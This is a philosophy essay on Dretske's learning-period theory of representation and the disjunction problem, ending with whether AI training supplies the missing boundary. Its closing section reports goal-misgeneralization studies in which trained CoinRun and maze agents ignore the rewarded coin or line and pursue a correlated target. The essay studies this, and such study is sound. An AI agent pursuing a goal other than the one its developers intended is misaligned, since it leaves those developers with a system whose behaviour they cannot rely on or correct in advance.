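
Conditioning raises a more exact problem. Rescorla's equipment delivered shocks at random during some tones, so the probability of a shock given the tone is 1 only if we hold something about the equipment fixed. We could assume that it is about to deliver a shock. The probability of a shock given the tone is then 1, but it is also 1 without the tone. Dretske's definition requires it to be less than 1 without the tone, so the tone carries no information about the shock.

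In the rustling grass example, the information R carries depends on which condition we hold fixed. If we hold fixed that there is no wind, the probability of a predator is 1 given a rustle and lower without one, so R carries the information that a predator is near. If we instead hold fixed that there are no predators, R carries the information that the wind is blowing. The second choice ignores fewer rustles, since the wind causes four in five. We prefer the first because we already assume that R is about predators, just as we could choose which temperature Fodor's coin represents only after deciding what the coin was for.

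Dretske's definition also takes into account what the receiver already knows, and a defender might hope to use this to raise the probability. An animal that knew there was no wind could tell from the rustle that a predator was near. But Dretske insisted that whatever the receiver knows must itself have come from signals that carried information, so the definition can be applied again until it no longer assumes any prior knowledge. Prior knowledge can't explain how a learner got her first concepts, though it can help someone who already has some.

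### Accepting a probability below 1

The alternative is to drop the requirement of certainty and let a state get its content from a good but imperfect correlation. This fits how animals learn, and Dretske moved towards it himself. In his 1986 paper, he said that a ringing doorbell means that someone is at the door partly because squirrels and woodpeckers don't happen to ring doorbells. No law of nature stops them, and if they started ringing them, a ringing bell would no longer mean that someone was there.

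Slater asks how reliable an indicator has to be. She imagines a retired psychologist who trains pigeons to push doorbells and releases more and more of them into the neighbourhood. At some point the bell stops being a sign of a visitor, but when that happens depends on what the person inside wants, and nothing about the bells or the pigeons determines it. Someone desperate for a cosmetic sold only door to door would keep answering the bell even if pigeons caused a great many of the rings. Slater concludes that this kind of indication is not the objective material that Dretske wanted, because it depends on people's beliefs and interests.

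A theorist could avoid this by setting a fixed threshold, but the choice of threshold affects which content a state has, as well as whether it has any. Suppose that during the lessons robins caused 86 tokens of B, other birds caused 6 and bats caused 8. Given B, the probability of a robin is 0.86, the probability of a bird is 0.92, and the probability of a bird or a bat is 1. Dretske's rule gives B the most specific content that meets the threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, B means "robin", and the child is wrong whenever a sparrow sets off B. With a threshold of 0.9 it means "bird", and with 0.95 it means "bird or bat". When the required probability was 1, Dretske could exclude "robin" because a sparrow would also have set off B. But this shows only that the probability of a robin is less than 1, which a lower threshold allows.

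Measuring the difference that Rescorla's rats responded to looks more promising, because it penalizes contents that are too broad. Suppose the teacher shows the child 100 birds and 100 bats, and the child responds with B to 90 of the birds and 10 of the bats.

- For "bird", the probability is 0.9 when B occurs and 0.1 when it doesn't, a difference of 0.8.
- For "bird or bat", the probability is 1 in both cases, so the difference is 0.
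- For "bird, or bat that looks like a bird to her", the probability is 1 when B occurs, because that description covers the 10 bats that fooled her. When B doesn't occur it is 0.1, because of the 10 birds she missed. The difference is 0.9.

This measure is better because it excludes "bird or bat", but it still favours a content that makes all her false alarms true. It also counts the 10 birds she missed as errors, but missing a bird is different from taking something else for one. Any measure of how well a state correlates with its causes will favour a description fitted to the mistakes, unless something other than the correlation rules that description out.

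The size of the difference also depends on which occasions we compare. For some of the rats, the probability of a shock in any two minutes of the session was 0.4, with or without the tone. If we also count the other 22 hours of the day, when there were no shocks, the probability of a shock without the tone falls to about 0.03. The tone then raises the probability a lot, and the rats should have been afraid of it. They weren't, so the hours outside the sessions evidently didn't count for them. A connection without exceptions is the same whichever occasions we choose, as long as the signal occurs on some of them. With a looser correlation, a theorist has to choose the occasions, and can't rely on what the learner's state is supposed to mean when choosing them.

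## What replaced the learning period, and did it do better?

After 1981 Dretske stopped explaining what a state represents by everything that had caused it during learning, and appealed instead to the state's function. He did this first in *Misrepresentation* (1986) and again in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), which gave a new account of where the function comes from. Fodor tried to explain content without relying on the learner's past. More recently, Nicholas Shea and others have returned to learning as one of several processes that can give a state a function.

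All these proposals face the questions that caused trouble for the learning period. Does the account have to draw a line somewhere in the learner's history? Can it exclude from a state's content things the learner never met but would have responded to?

### Functional meaning

The 1986 paper starts from natural meaning, the way that smoke means fire, and adds a kind of meaning that allows for error. Suppose the needle of a gas gauge sticks at "full" while the tank is empty. The needle's position doesn't naturally mean that the tank is full, because the tank isn't full. But it still has what Dretske called the functional meaning that the tank is full, because the gauge has the function of indicating how much gas is in the tank and does so partly by pointing to "full" when the tank is full.

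The gauge got its function from engineers, who already had minds. Feser (2010) explains that Dretske therefore looked for natural functions, which nobody assigns and which most plausibly come from biological needs. Barry Loewer apparently saw the appeal to functions as a significant departure from the 1981 theory, while Slater thinks the difference is mostly one of emphasis. Dretske wrote in 1986 that the 1981 theory had been about the information a state developed to carry.

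The magnetic bacteria showed Dretske that biological need does not determine whether their magnets have the function of indicating safe water or only the local magnetic field. Slater thinks natural selection does determine this, since the magnets would probably never have evolved if the field had not pointed towards safe water. Dretske answered this sort of objection in a note about fruit flies. A light sensor helps the fly reach humid places by indicating how bright the light is, because dark places tend to be humid. We can explain the sensor's usefulness without supposing that anything in the fly indicates humidity. Dretske concluded that organisms as simple as the bacteria have no clear capacity to misrepresent, and that animals acquire one when they can learn.

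### An animal that learns new cues

His argument uses the kind of conditioning that made Rescorla's rats fear a tone. Suppose an animal hides whenever it is in state R. At first only the smell of a fox puts it into R. Later a certain rustle does too, and then a certain shadow.

1. At first R indicates the smell, and it also indicates a fox, because the smell is a sign of a fox.
2. Conditioning allows the rustle and the shadow to set off R as well.
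3. R therefore has no lasting connection with any one stimulus. It indicates the smell, then the smell or the rustle, then the smell or the rustle or the shadow, and the list can go on growing.
4. A state can have the function of indicating something only if it indicates that thing throughout.
5. So R doesn't have the function of indicating any of these stimuli, or any particular list of them.
6. Each new stimulus came to set off R because it was itself a sign of a fox. So R has indicated a fox throughout.
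7. R therefore has the function of indicating a fox. If the wind makes the same rustle and sets off R, that token is false.

This would explain why a state can be about a fox and not about a smell or an image on the retina, which the 1981 account had trouble explaining. But it does less to answer Fodor's objection about the cat on a dark night. Suppose this animal can't tell badgers from foxes by smell, sound or shadow. Then R has indicated "fox or badger" throughout, whichever cues the animal has learned, and by the same argument that is R's content. If the animal has never met a badger, the badger is an untested cause, and the argument doesn't exclude it from R's content.

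The stimuli can also be described in a way that does not change, since at every stage R indicates that some stimulus is present that could come to set it off. Dretske could reply that indicating this is an odd job for a state to have. That seems right, but he would then be relying on our sense of what makes a sensible job, and he introduced the learning period to avoid that.

Slater finds an ambiguity in step 4. A sheltered animal might be able to learn any number of new cues but only ever meet the smell. If step 4 requires only that the connection has in fact stayed the same, the smell passes despite the animal's ability to learn. If it requires that the connection could not have changed, the smell fails, but Dretske can't require that, because his doorbell's connection with visitors could have changed too. He can exclude the smell only by appealing to cues that the animal might have learned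 and didn't, so his account again depends on what would have happened.

Slater also asks how long a connection has to last. If the animal relied on smell alone for ten years before it learned the rustle as a cue, we could say that R had one functional meaning during those years and another afterwards. This account would then have a doubtful boundary for every new cue, while the learning period had only one. Step 6 holds only for Slater's Perfect Learner, which never learns a false sign.

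### Recruitment

In *Explaining Behavior* Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the difference with a friend's garage door, which opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and the motor starts. These events are the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the reason someone connected the thermostat to the garage door and not to the furnace. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, or perhaps it lets the dog out.

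Dretske applied the distinction to a rat that gets food by pressing a bar, but only while a light is on. The light produces some state C in the rat, which at first has no effect on its paws but makes it press the bar after enough rewarded presses. The light now triggers each press, but it doesn't explain why C came to control the paw. Dretske's explanation was that learning had recruited C as a cause of the movement because C indicated that the light was on, and pressing brought food only then. C thereby acquired the function of indicating the light, and so came to represent it. He thought this happened "at the very moment" when the fact that C indicated the light began to explain something. He also regarded such a state as a simple kind of belief.

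Dretske thus needs to know why a connection formed, but no longer has to count everything that happened while it was forming. Suppose a passing car's headlights set off C halfway through training, and the rat presses the bar and gets nothing. If the 1981 account counted that token, C would mean "lamp or headlights". In the 1988 account, the headlights don't help explain why C gained control of the paw, because the press brought no food. So it matters little whether the car passed before or after training ended.

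Neurobiology gives some support to this picture. Lockery and Stich describe the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than 20 sensory neurons in the siphon connect to the neurons that move the gill. When experimenters shocked the tail while one of these sensory neurons was active, the gill came to respond more strongly to that neuron, but not to another whose activity they had not paired with the shock. As Dretske's account requires, the neuron that gained control was the one that indicated the relevant touch.

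But the training gradually strengthened a connection that was already there, so there may be no precise moment at which learning recruits a state. This vagueness is less harmful than the vagueness about when lessons end, because it may leave unclear whether C represents anything yet, but not whether C means "lamp" or "lamp or headlights".

### Monarchs, viceroys and a drunken master

Stich mainly objected that the explanation of how C acquired its function often fits several contents equally well. Monarch butterflies, for example, store a foul-tasting substance from the plants they eat. Viceroys look like monarchs but taste fine. A bird that has eaten some monarchs learns to avoid them through a state C, which it enters when it sees one.

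Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, imagines a species of bird that lives across a wide region. At one end there are only monarchs, so C wouldn't occur without one and indicates monarchs. At the other end monarchs and viceroys are both common, and the birds can't tell them apart by sight, so C indicates only "monarch or viceroy". Viceroys become gradually rarer toward the monarch-only end, and Stich sees no principled way to say where C starts to indicate monarchs alone. We therefore can't say whether a bird from the middle makes a mistake when it avoids a rare viceroy.

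Stich's case raises both of the questions that the 1981 account faced. Viceroys that the birds at the far end would have taken for monarchs change what C indicates, even if those birds never met a viceroy during their training. So a cause that was absent from training can still affect the content. And although Dretske no longer has to say when learning ends, he now has to say where the bird's habitat ends, which can be just as hard.

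Lockery and Stich then ask what C represents in a bird that has eaten many foul monarchs, a viceroy or two and one monarch that happened to taste all right. For Dretske, C represents whatever explains why it gained control of the behaviour. Only the foul monarchs taught the bird anything, so C should represent foul monarchs. But by the same reasoning, if the rat's presses earn food only some of the times the light is on, C should represent only the flashes when pressing earns food. They think any sensible theory would say that C represents the light. One could answer that C represents whatever the animal can't distinguish from the cases it learned from, but then C also represents viceroys, and the bird never makes a mistake.

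There is some reason to think C represents foul monarchs, since a bird that refuses a harmless butterfly loses a meal. But if C sometimes occurs when the monarch is harmless, it doesn't strictly indicate foul ones. To keep this content, Dretske would have to let C indicate foul monarchs with a probability below 1, and any such probability brings difficulties.

Stich's version of the rat example raises a related problem, because C indicates several things at once. The experimenter closes a switch that turns on the light and also connects the bar to the food dispenser, so C indicates that the light is on, that the switch is closed and that pressing the bar will now bring food. The fact about food explains the training at least as well as the fact about the light. Stich also gives a more natural case, about a dog called Fido whose master, Clyde, beats him when drunk. Clyde fumbles with the lock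 on those nights, and Fido has learned to hide when he hears the fumbling. The state that makes him hide might mean that there is a certain sound, that Clyde is drunk or that a beating is coming. If Clyde comes home sober one night and fumbles because his hands are cold, Fido is right on the first reading and wrong on the other two. Stich said that his intuitions about functions couldn't settle which reading was correct.

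He and Lockery thought recruitment helps to explain why one bird avoids viceroys when another of the same species doesn't, which a description of the birds' present wiring would leave out. But they doubted it could yield the precise beliefs people have. A man can believe the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond without knowing how to tell a diamond from a fake.

### Dennett's coin machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned whether there is always a fact about what a state means. His example was a vending machine that accepts American quarters. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock, so a standard machine can't distinguish them from quarters. If someone moves the machine to Panama and a customer inserts a quarter-balboa, the machine enters the same internal state as it would for a quarter. Whether this is an error depends on what the machine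 is now for. If a Panamanian company chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, accepting the first one is not an error. If it arrived by accident, Dennett thought, its first acceptance means nothing, and it acquires a new function once people start to rely on it.

Dretske would have agreed about the machine, whose functions come from people. But Dennett thought the same was true of animals and people, and recruited states seem to face a similar problem. Suppose someone moves the trained rat to a box where the food comes with a different lamp, which the rat can't distinguish from the old one. On the first day C represents the old lamp, so the rat is wrong. After a year, the new lamp has accompanied every reward that year, and it explains why C still controls the paw. Dretske must say either that the original wiring fixes the content for good or that the content changes during the year.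 The first answer is clear but makes the rat wrong for the rest of its life, and the second brings back the problem of the boundary.

Dennett also asked why learning should have a privileged place. If an animal's own trials and errors can give a state a function, those of its ancestors should be able to as well. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, and this behaviour has an obvious point although the chick has learned nothing. Dretske answered that beliefs and reasons explain behaviour that an animal acquires during its own life, and that nothing innate could be a belief. In *Dretske and His Critics* (1991), Dennett treated learning as one of several ways in which a state's meaning can come to match its effects. Dretske, replying in the same volume, still gave learning a special role.

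His reason, in *Explaining Behavior*, was that selection doesn't explain why an individual has the traits it has. If rabbits with a certain kind of neuron survive and others don't, this explains why the surviving rabbits have such neurons. It doesn't explain why a given rabbit has them, since it would have had the same genes however its rivals had fared. By contrast, the rat's own wiring changed because C indicated the light. The distinction is fair, but it concerns which states can explain an individual's behaviour by their content. A state could have a function, and so be able to misrepresent, without explaining behaviour in that way. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske gave evolution a larger role, holding that sensory experiences get their functions from evolution and beliefs get theirs from learning.

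### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, from *Psychosemantics* (1987) and *A Theory of Content* (1990), does not use functions. Roughly, a state type D means "dog" if three conditions hold.

1. It is a law that dogs cause tokens of D.
2. Other things, such as cats on dark nights, cause tokens of D too.
3. The other things cause D only because dogs do, and dogs would still cause D even if the other things did not.

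The third condition gives the theory its name. A cat on a dark night causes D because it looks like a dog and dogs cause D. If dogs stopped causing D in the pupil, the cat would stop causing it too. But she could learn to recognise cats in the dark and still respond to dogs with D.

Fodor thus accepted that the cat would have caused D during the lessons, and would cause it now, and argued that this doesn't matter. Theories that relied on content-fixing situations had to exclude the cat from them, but Fodor could let it cause D anywhere and needed no boundary between the learning period and what follows. In reply to worries about how people learn their concepts, he said that the dependence must hold among a person's present dispositions, however she acquired them. Innate states can therefore misrepresent as easily as learned ones. He considered adding that dogs must actually have caused some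 tokens of D, which would make content depend partly on history but would not require a date after which errors begin.

It is harder to show that the dependence exists without assuming what the state means. In *Covariance II*, Cummins considers a person in whom mice cause a state because they look "mousey". Shrews look mousey too, so they cause the same state. Fodor needs it to be the case that shrews wouldn't cause the state if mice didn't, but that mice might still cause it if shrews didn't. There are three ways to break the connections between the animals and the state.

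| What changes | Do mice still cause the state? | Do shrews still cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mousey looks no longer cause the state | No | No |
| Shrews no longer look mousey | Yes | No |
| Mice no longer look mousey, perhaps through a disfiguring disease | No | Yes |

Fodor wants it to be true that shrews would stop causing the state if mice did, but that mice would go on causing it if shrews stopped. For the first, he must suppose that mousey looks no longer cause the state, and for the second, that shrews no longer look mousey. Cummins objects that no single way of breaking the connections gives both results. This seems less serious than he suggests, since we often imagine different changes when we consider different counterfactuals. The harder question is why a disease that changed how mice look wouldn't count as breaking their connection with the state. If mice caught it, shrews would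 go on causing the state without them, and the dependence would fail. Saying that the disease merely disguises the mice, and leaves the state's real connection with them intact, assumes that the state is about mice.

Cummins similarly argues that Fodor has the explanation backwards. A token that a shrew causes is false because the state means "mouse". The dependence may be a consequence of that fact, and if so it can't also be what makes the state mean "mouse". Slater finds a related circularity in Fodor's account of error. Fodor describes misrepresentation as applying a symbol wrongly when labelling something, but Slater argues that the idea of applying a symbol already relies on the concepts he wants to explain.

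The table also suggests a rival content. If mousey looks stopped causing the state, mice would stop causing it too, but if mice no longer looked mousey, mousey looks would still cause it. So the connection with mice depends on the connection with the looks, but not vice versa. By Fodor's test the state should mean "mousey look", and the shrew has caused no error. Fodor's answer in 1990 resembled Dretske's in 1986. A mouse can affect the senses in indefinitely many ways, and Fodor doubted that any law could connect a state with such an open-ended list. This may rule out appearances as the content, but it doesn't obviously answer Dennett's suggestion that a state we take to mean "horse" might mean "horse, or other four-legged animal that resembles a horse".

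Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a problem for Dretske's and Fodor's theories and for Ruth Millikan's evolutionary theory. Objects could turn out to have no colours of the kind we seem to see, in which case our experiences of colour would always be wrong in the same way. Such consistent error is hard to allow for on these theories. On Fodor's, for example, if nothing were red, no law could connect red things with an experience of red. The experience would have to mean something else, such as whatever property of surfaces regularly causes it, and it would then usually be right.

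Even at Rutgers, where Fodor taught, some philosophers came to think that the whole project had failed. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosophy blog post, reports that three people connected with the department said it was accepted wisdom there that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post disagrees and says that Dretske, Millikan and Fodor made important progress.

### Learning as a source of functions

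Evolutionary theorists changed the question in another way, by asking what a state makes an animal do. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau uses the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. On his account the leopard call is true if there is a leopard, whatever caused the call, because running into a tree is the right way to survive a leopard. In 1981 Dretske had denied that a belief's content depends on the behaviour it produces. When he turned to recruitment he moved towards these theorists, since a state now needed a job in controlling movement, but he still took its content from what it indicated.

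Some recent accounts combine the two ideas and keep a role for learning. In *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* (2019), Justin Garson argues that a part can acquire a function by outlasting its rivals within one body, as well as by helping its owner have more offspring. For example, a connection between two neurons acquires a function during the animal's life if it survives because its activity is useful while neighbouring connections disappear.

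Shea gives the fullest version in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). A system has what he calls a task function when it can bring about some outcome from a range of starting points and in varied conditions, and when there is a suitable explanation of why it does so. The explanation may be that the outcome helped the animal's ancestors to reproduce, that it helped the animal itself to survive, or that feedback taught the animal to produce it. Shea also allows functions that come from a designer. Internal states represent things because of the part they play in producing the outcome. In the simplest case, a state represents a condition in the world when it correlates with that condition and the correlation directly helps to explain how the system succeeds. The correlation need only change the probability of the condition, not make it certain.

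The chick that pecks at seeds and small pebbles illustrates how Shea's account differs from Dretske's 1981 account. Suppose that half the small objects in the yard are seeds, and that a state R makes the chick peck. Of the first 100 tokens of R, seeds cause 80 and pebbles 20. On Dretske's definition, R couldn't mean anything narrower than "seed or pebble". Shea's account instead relies on the fact that R raises the probability of a seed from 0.5 to 0.8, which explains how the chick feeds itself. R correlates perfectly with "seed, or pebble that looks like a seed", but pebbles don't feed the chick, so the correlation with them doesn't help to explain its success.

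On this account the chick's learning never has to end. If another 20 pebbles fool it next month, R still represents seeds, because the pebbles contribute nothing to its feeding. A boundary matters only if the source of success changes, for instance if somebody replaces the seeds with nourishing beads. The point at which task functions begin is also somewhat vague. Shea accepts that an animal that came into existence by chance would have none at first, and would acquire them as the results of its behaviour began to explain why it kept behaving that way.

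Untested causes are also less of a problem, since an unfamiliar pebble would not have fed the chick. The untried paste still leaves it open whether R means "seed" or "food", but Shea doesn't think that the states of such simple systems always have perfectly definite contents. This doesn't prevent his account from explaining error, because R misrepresents a pebble on either reading.

Shea's account keeps two of Dretske's ideas from 1981. Learning can set a standard that later tokens of a state fail to meet, and correlations between the state and the world help to determine that standard. Shea doesn't need the certainty that Dretske required, or a period in which error is impossible. He also relies on the consequences of behaviour, which Dretske had excluded. The chick can make mistakes from its first week because pecking a seed has different consequences from pecking a pebble.

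Frances Egan responded in *Content Is Pragmatic* (2020) that the contents theorists assign to such states depend partly on their own explanatory purposes. If she is right, Shea's account may be good science without meeting the naturalistic condition as Dretske and Fodor wanted. Shea can answer that the chick would have fed on seeds no matter who described it. That seems right about the feeding, but a theorist might still have to choose between "seed" and "food" by deciding which explanation is more useful.

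Shea also limits the theory to the kind of states that cognitive scientists find below the level of conscious thought, such as those that guide a reaching hand. He doesn't offer it as a theory of belief, so it doesn't cover the child's concept of a bird, which was Dretske's own example. His later book *Concepts at the Interface* (2024) is mainly about what concepts do in thinking. The child's feedback comes mostly from other people, who can also mistake a distant airplane for a bird, whereas a seed feeds the chick regardless of what anyone thinks.

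## Does an AI model's training phase supply the missing boundary?

Dretske's 1981 account requires learning to end, and Fodor objected that in people it has no clear end. Neural networks, which underlie today's AI models, seem to fit the account better. Engineers usually train a network, stop, and then use it without changing it further, and they can say to the second when training stopped. Dretske's account might therefore be right for AI models even if it fails for children.

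Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reports that in 1993 Dretske declared genuine artificial intelligence impossible, arguing that genuine intelligence must come from learning and that nothing artificial can be produced that way. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had mentioned learning in connectionist systems (neural networks) in *Explaining Behavior*. Butlin thinks training a network can reasonably be called learning, since feedback changes the network systematically and improves its performance.

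### From training to deployment

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet receives a picture and assigns a probability to each category. A program compares the result with the correct label and adjusts the weights slightly, so that the correct category would get a higher probability next time. After many pictures, a pattern of activity among the units, P, tends to occur when the picture shows a panda, and P makes AlexNet give "panda" a high probability.

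Engineers eventually stop adjusting the weights and save them in a file called a checkpoint. In deployment, new pictures still activate the units but no longer change the weights. Dretske's account is easy to apply here. The state type P gets its content from the pictures AlexNet received before the last adjustment, so if a picture of a badger sets off P a month later, that token falsely represents the badger as a panda.

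AlexNet may not have a state like P, and such a state may not represent anything. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding 2023) offers a framework for judging claims of this kind about the components of language models. For the comparison with Dretske, we can assume that P exists and has some content.

The exact date of the last adjustment solves the problem of the child who saw an airplane at lesson 40, when she was neither clearly still learning nor clearly finished. A training log can list every picture that came before that adjustment, so each picture either counts towards P's content or doesn't. The adjustment is also a physical event, so a theorist can describe it without semantic words.

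Freezing the weights also lets engineers show the final checkpoint every training picture again, without changing the network, and see which ones set off P. A child can't be tested this way, because each repetition would be another lesson. The test might help with mistakes during training. Early on, P must have occurred for many pictures without pandas, so over the whole of training it never carried the information that a picture showed a panda. But if P now occurs for every panda in the training set and for nothing else there, a theorist could say that these final responses fix its content and ignore the early ones. This wouldn't always work, because many networks still get some training pictures wrong at the end. Relying on the final responses also changes the proposal, because the learning period then matters only as a source of test pictures.

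Butlin asks whether a system that engineers have trained with rewards is still an agent, something that performs actions, after they have "frozen" it. He prefers to say that an action must result from the right kind of learning, as a frozen system's outputs still do, rather than that an agent must still be able to learn, which would mean a frozen system is no longer an agent. This is close to Dretske's idea that a state keeps the content it acquired during the learning period. But Butlin is discussing Dretske's later theory, and his topic is agency. He doesn't apply the 1981 learning period to networks or ask whether their training answers Fodor, so that comparison goes beyond his paper. He also doesn't need an end date for learning, because he thinks that systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do.

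### Several end dates

AlexNet's training had one end, but chatbot training usually has several stages. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how, in pretraining, a large language model receives an enormous amount of text and predicts each next token, in the engineers' sense of a word or part of a word. After each prediction, a program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable.

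Engineers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. In one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt by norms such as truthfulness and harmlessness. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings. The engineers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 blog post about their paper of the same name, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that fine-tuning has become more and more central to what the models can do. A theorist therefore has to count it as a substantial part of the learning.

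Suppose that at the end of pretraining a state F occurs whenever the text is about a fish or a porpoise, because many old books call porpoises fish. During fine-tuning, answers that call porpoises fish get low scores, and by the end F occurs only for the fish in the training material. After release, a sailor's odd description of a porpoise sets off F. If the learning period ended with pretraining, F means "fish or porpoise" and this occurrence is true, but if it ended with fine-tuning, F means "fish" and the occurrence is false. Each stage has an exact end date, but the theorist still has to choose which one ends the learning period.

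The last adjustment before release is the obvious place to end the learning period, because it produces the model people use, but a copy of the network may go on learning. Suppose engineers copy a checkpoint, and one copy starts answering customers while the other continues training. Before training changes the second copy's weights, both copies receive the sailor's description, and it activates F in each. The same thing happens inside them, since they have the same weights and the same input. On Dretske's account, a state can't misrepresent anything until learning ends, so only the first copy has made a mistake, even though the two tokens of F differ only in what happens to the weights afterwards.

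A third difficulty is that later training can erase what a network learned earlier. Butlin describes DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games using the score as its reward, and lost its ability to play one game when engineers trained it on another. If the learning period includes everything before the last adjustment, screens from the first game still help to fix the content of DQN's states, although they may no longer explain anything it does. If it includes only the second game, a theorist has to divide training into episodes. This is easy when the episodes are different games, but harder when they are parts of one long run through a large body of text.

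### Learning from prompts and stored notes

A released language model can pick up a new task from its prompt even though its weights are fixed. This is called in-context learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which the prompt paired some colour words with the three numbers that computers use to specify a colour. The model then had to give the numbers for other colour words. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, did well.

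Coelho Mollo and Millière count in-context learning as genuine learning. They cite research that found it functionally equivalent to a form of weight adjustment, even though no weights change. What the model learns this way is lost once it finishes with the prompt, but they think that in the meantime the model may acquire a function and so be able to misrepresent. If they are right, a model may still learn after its training phase has ended.

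A conversation with an AI model often has no clear point at which learning ends, although a prompt with examples might seem to have one at the last example. A user may ask for the code for navy, say that the answer is too light, ask for teal, and later mention that the model has been mixing up the order of the numbers. The model is using what it has learned while still being corrected, like a two-year-old learning the word "dog". Picking one message as the last lesson would be as arbitrary as picking one day in the child's life.

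Many systems also keep information between conversations. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in a 2026 post that developers now combine language models with retrieval, external memory, code execution and other tools. They ask whether the content in such systems belongs to the base model, the temporary state of the whole arrangement, or one of its parts, and they suggest that different components may get their content from different histories. The choice of component also determines when the learning period ends.

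| What counts as the learner | What can change after release | When learning ends |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | Nothing, unless engineers update them | At the last update |
| The network and its current prompt | The text of the conversation | At no clear point before the conversation ends |
| The network and its stored notes | The notes, from one day to the next | Possibly never, while the system is in use |

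Suppose an assistant had a stored note last week that "the Jaguar" meant its owner's car, and now has one that it means her cat. Its weights haven't changed, but it responds differently to the same sentence. If the learner is the network alone, it has learned nothing. That seems too strict, since a person can learn from what she writes in a diary and looks up later. But if the notes are part of the learner, we can no longer use the checkpoint's date to determine when learning stopped.

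Engineers could also keep adjusting the weights as new data arrive while people use the system, a practice researchers call continual learning. Butlin says only that engineers "sometimes" stop reinforcement learning once a system performs well enough and then let it operate with what it has learned. Engineers decide whether to stop, and no feature of the network requires them to. If a developer adjusted the weights every night in response to the day's complaints, the system would be in much the same position as a child whose parents go on correcting her.

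### Why freezing makes the main objection stronger

Some networks are trained once, keep no stored notes and receive no later updates. Their learning period has the definite end that Dretske's account needs. But Fodor already assumed such an end in his main objection, which is about untested cases, so finding one does not answer him.

The activity of the network's units depends only on its weights and the picture it receives. The weights are frozen after training, so the network responds to a picture it first receives after release exactly as the final checkpoint would have on the last day of training. If a picture of a badger sets off P in deployment, the same picture would have set off P before training ended. So P means something like "panda or badger that looks like one", and the token of P that the badger picture sets off is true.

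Fodor had to assume that a misleading case would have had the same effect on a person during the learning period. For a frozen network this follows from the arithmetic, since the same input and the same weights give the same output. The network also can't make the mistakes people make when their eyesight fails, because it doesn't change with age. In this respect a sharp boundary makes the proposal worse off, because fixing the weights gives training an exact end date but also ensures that the network responds in the same way on both sides of it.

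A model's behavior after release can still differ slightly from its behavior in training. Engineers may round the weights before release to save memory, and a computer chip may occasionally make an error. If a badger sets off P only because of the rounding, Dretske can say that the token is false. Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce two different answers. But most of the errors people complain about have other causes. A classifier that labels badgers as pandas usually does so because its training left it unable to tell them apart.

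A more interesting reply is that if the badger picture had been in the training set with the right label, the program would have adjusted the weights, and the finished network might not have responded to badgers with P. This is often true, but it shows what a better-trained network with different weights would do, and the question is what P means in this one. Even in training, P would have occurred before the adjustment. Dretske could use the adjustment to exclude badgers from P's content only if the label helps determine what P means.

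### The CoinRun agents

An experiment from 2021 shows how much completed training can leave open. It used CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether trained agents (systems that choose actions) can cope with new levels. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. It is rewarded only for touching the coin. A program generates the levels, so engineers can have as many as they like.

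Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million time steps on a version of the game with 100,000 levels, in which the coin always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got through the levels well, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

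An agent that always runs to the right will touch some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, trained an agent in the same way and found that it got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. It also reports that the agent kept moving to the right past the coin.

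These experiments concern goals, and they didn't identify a particular internal state with content. But suppose that some state G makes the agent head right. In every training level, heading right led to both the coin and the end of the level, so G correlated with both. Moving the coin shows that G depends on the direction and not on the coin. So on Dretske's account, G means something like "the end of the level is that way". When the agent runs past a coin in the middle of the level, it loses the reward, but G is still true.

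The date training ended does not affect this verdict. Langosco and colleagues would have gotten the same result whether they tested the final checkpoint before or after declaring training finished.

A single training phase with one end point even left two parts of the same agent responding to different things. The actor, which chooses the moves, responded to the direction, and the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, responded to the end wall. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor carried on through it in all 114 cases.

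In a similar experiment, an agent got its reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test had a red line and a yellow gem instead, and the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases, not counting those in which the red line was in its way. The training fitted "yellow thing" and "diagonal line" equally well. The agent went wrong if the designers wanted it to reach lines, but not if they wanted it to reach yellow things. Nothing about the agent or its training decides between these descriptions unless the designers' intentions also count.

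Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of AI models are partly or wholly alien, because a model may follow features that help it predict or earn reward but don't match the way people divide up the world. They may be right, so G may mean neither "coin" nor "end of the level". But Dretske's account would make every network's contents alien in one particular way, by having them cover whatever things the network confuses with one another.

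### More varied lessons

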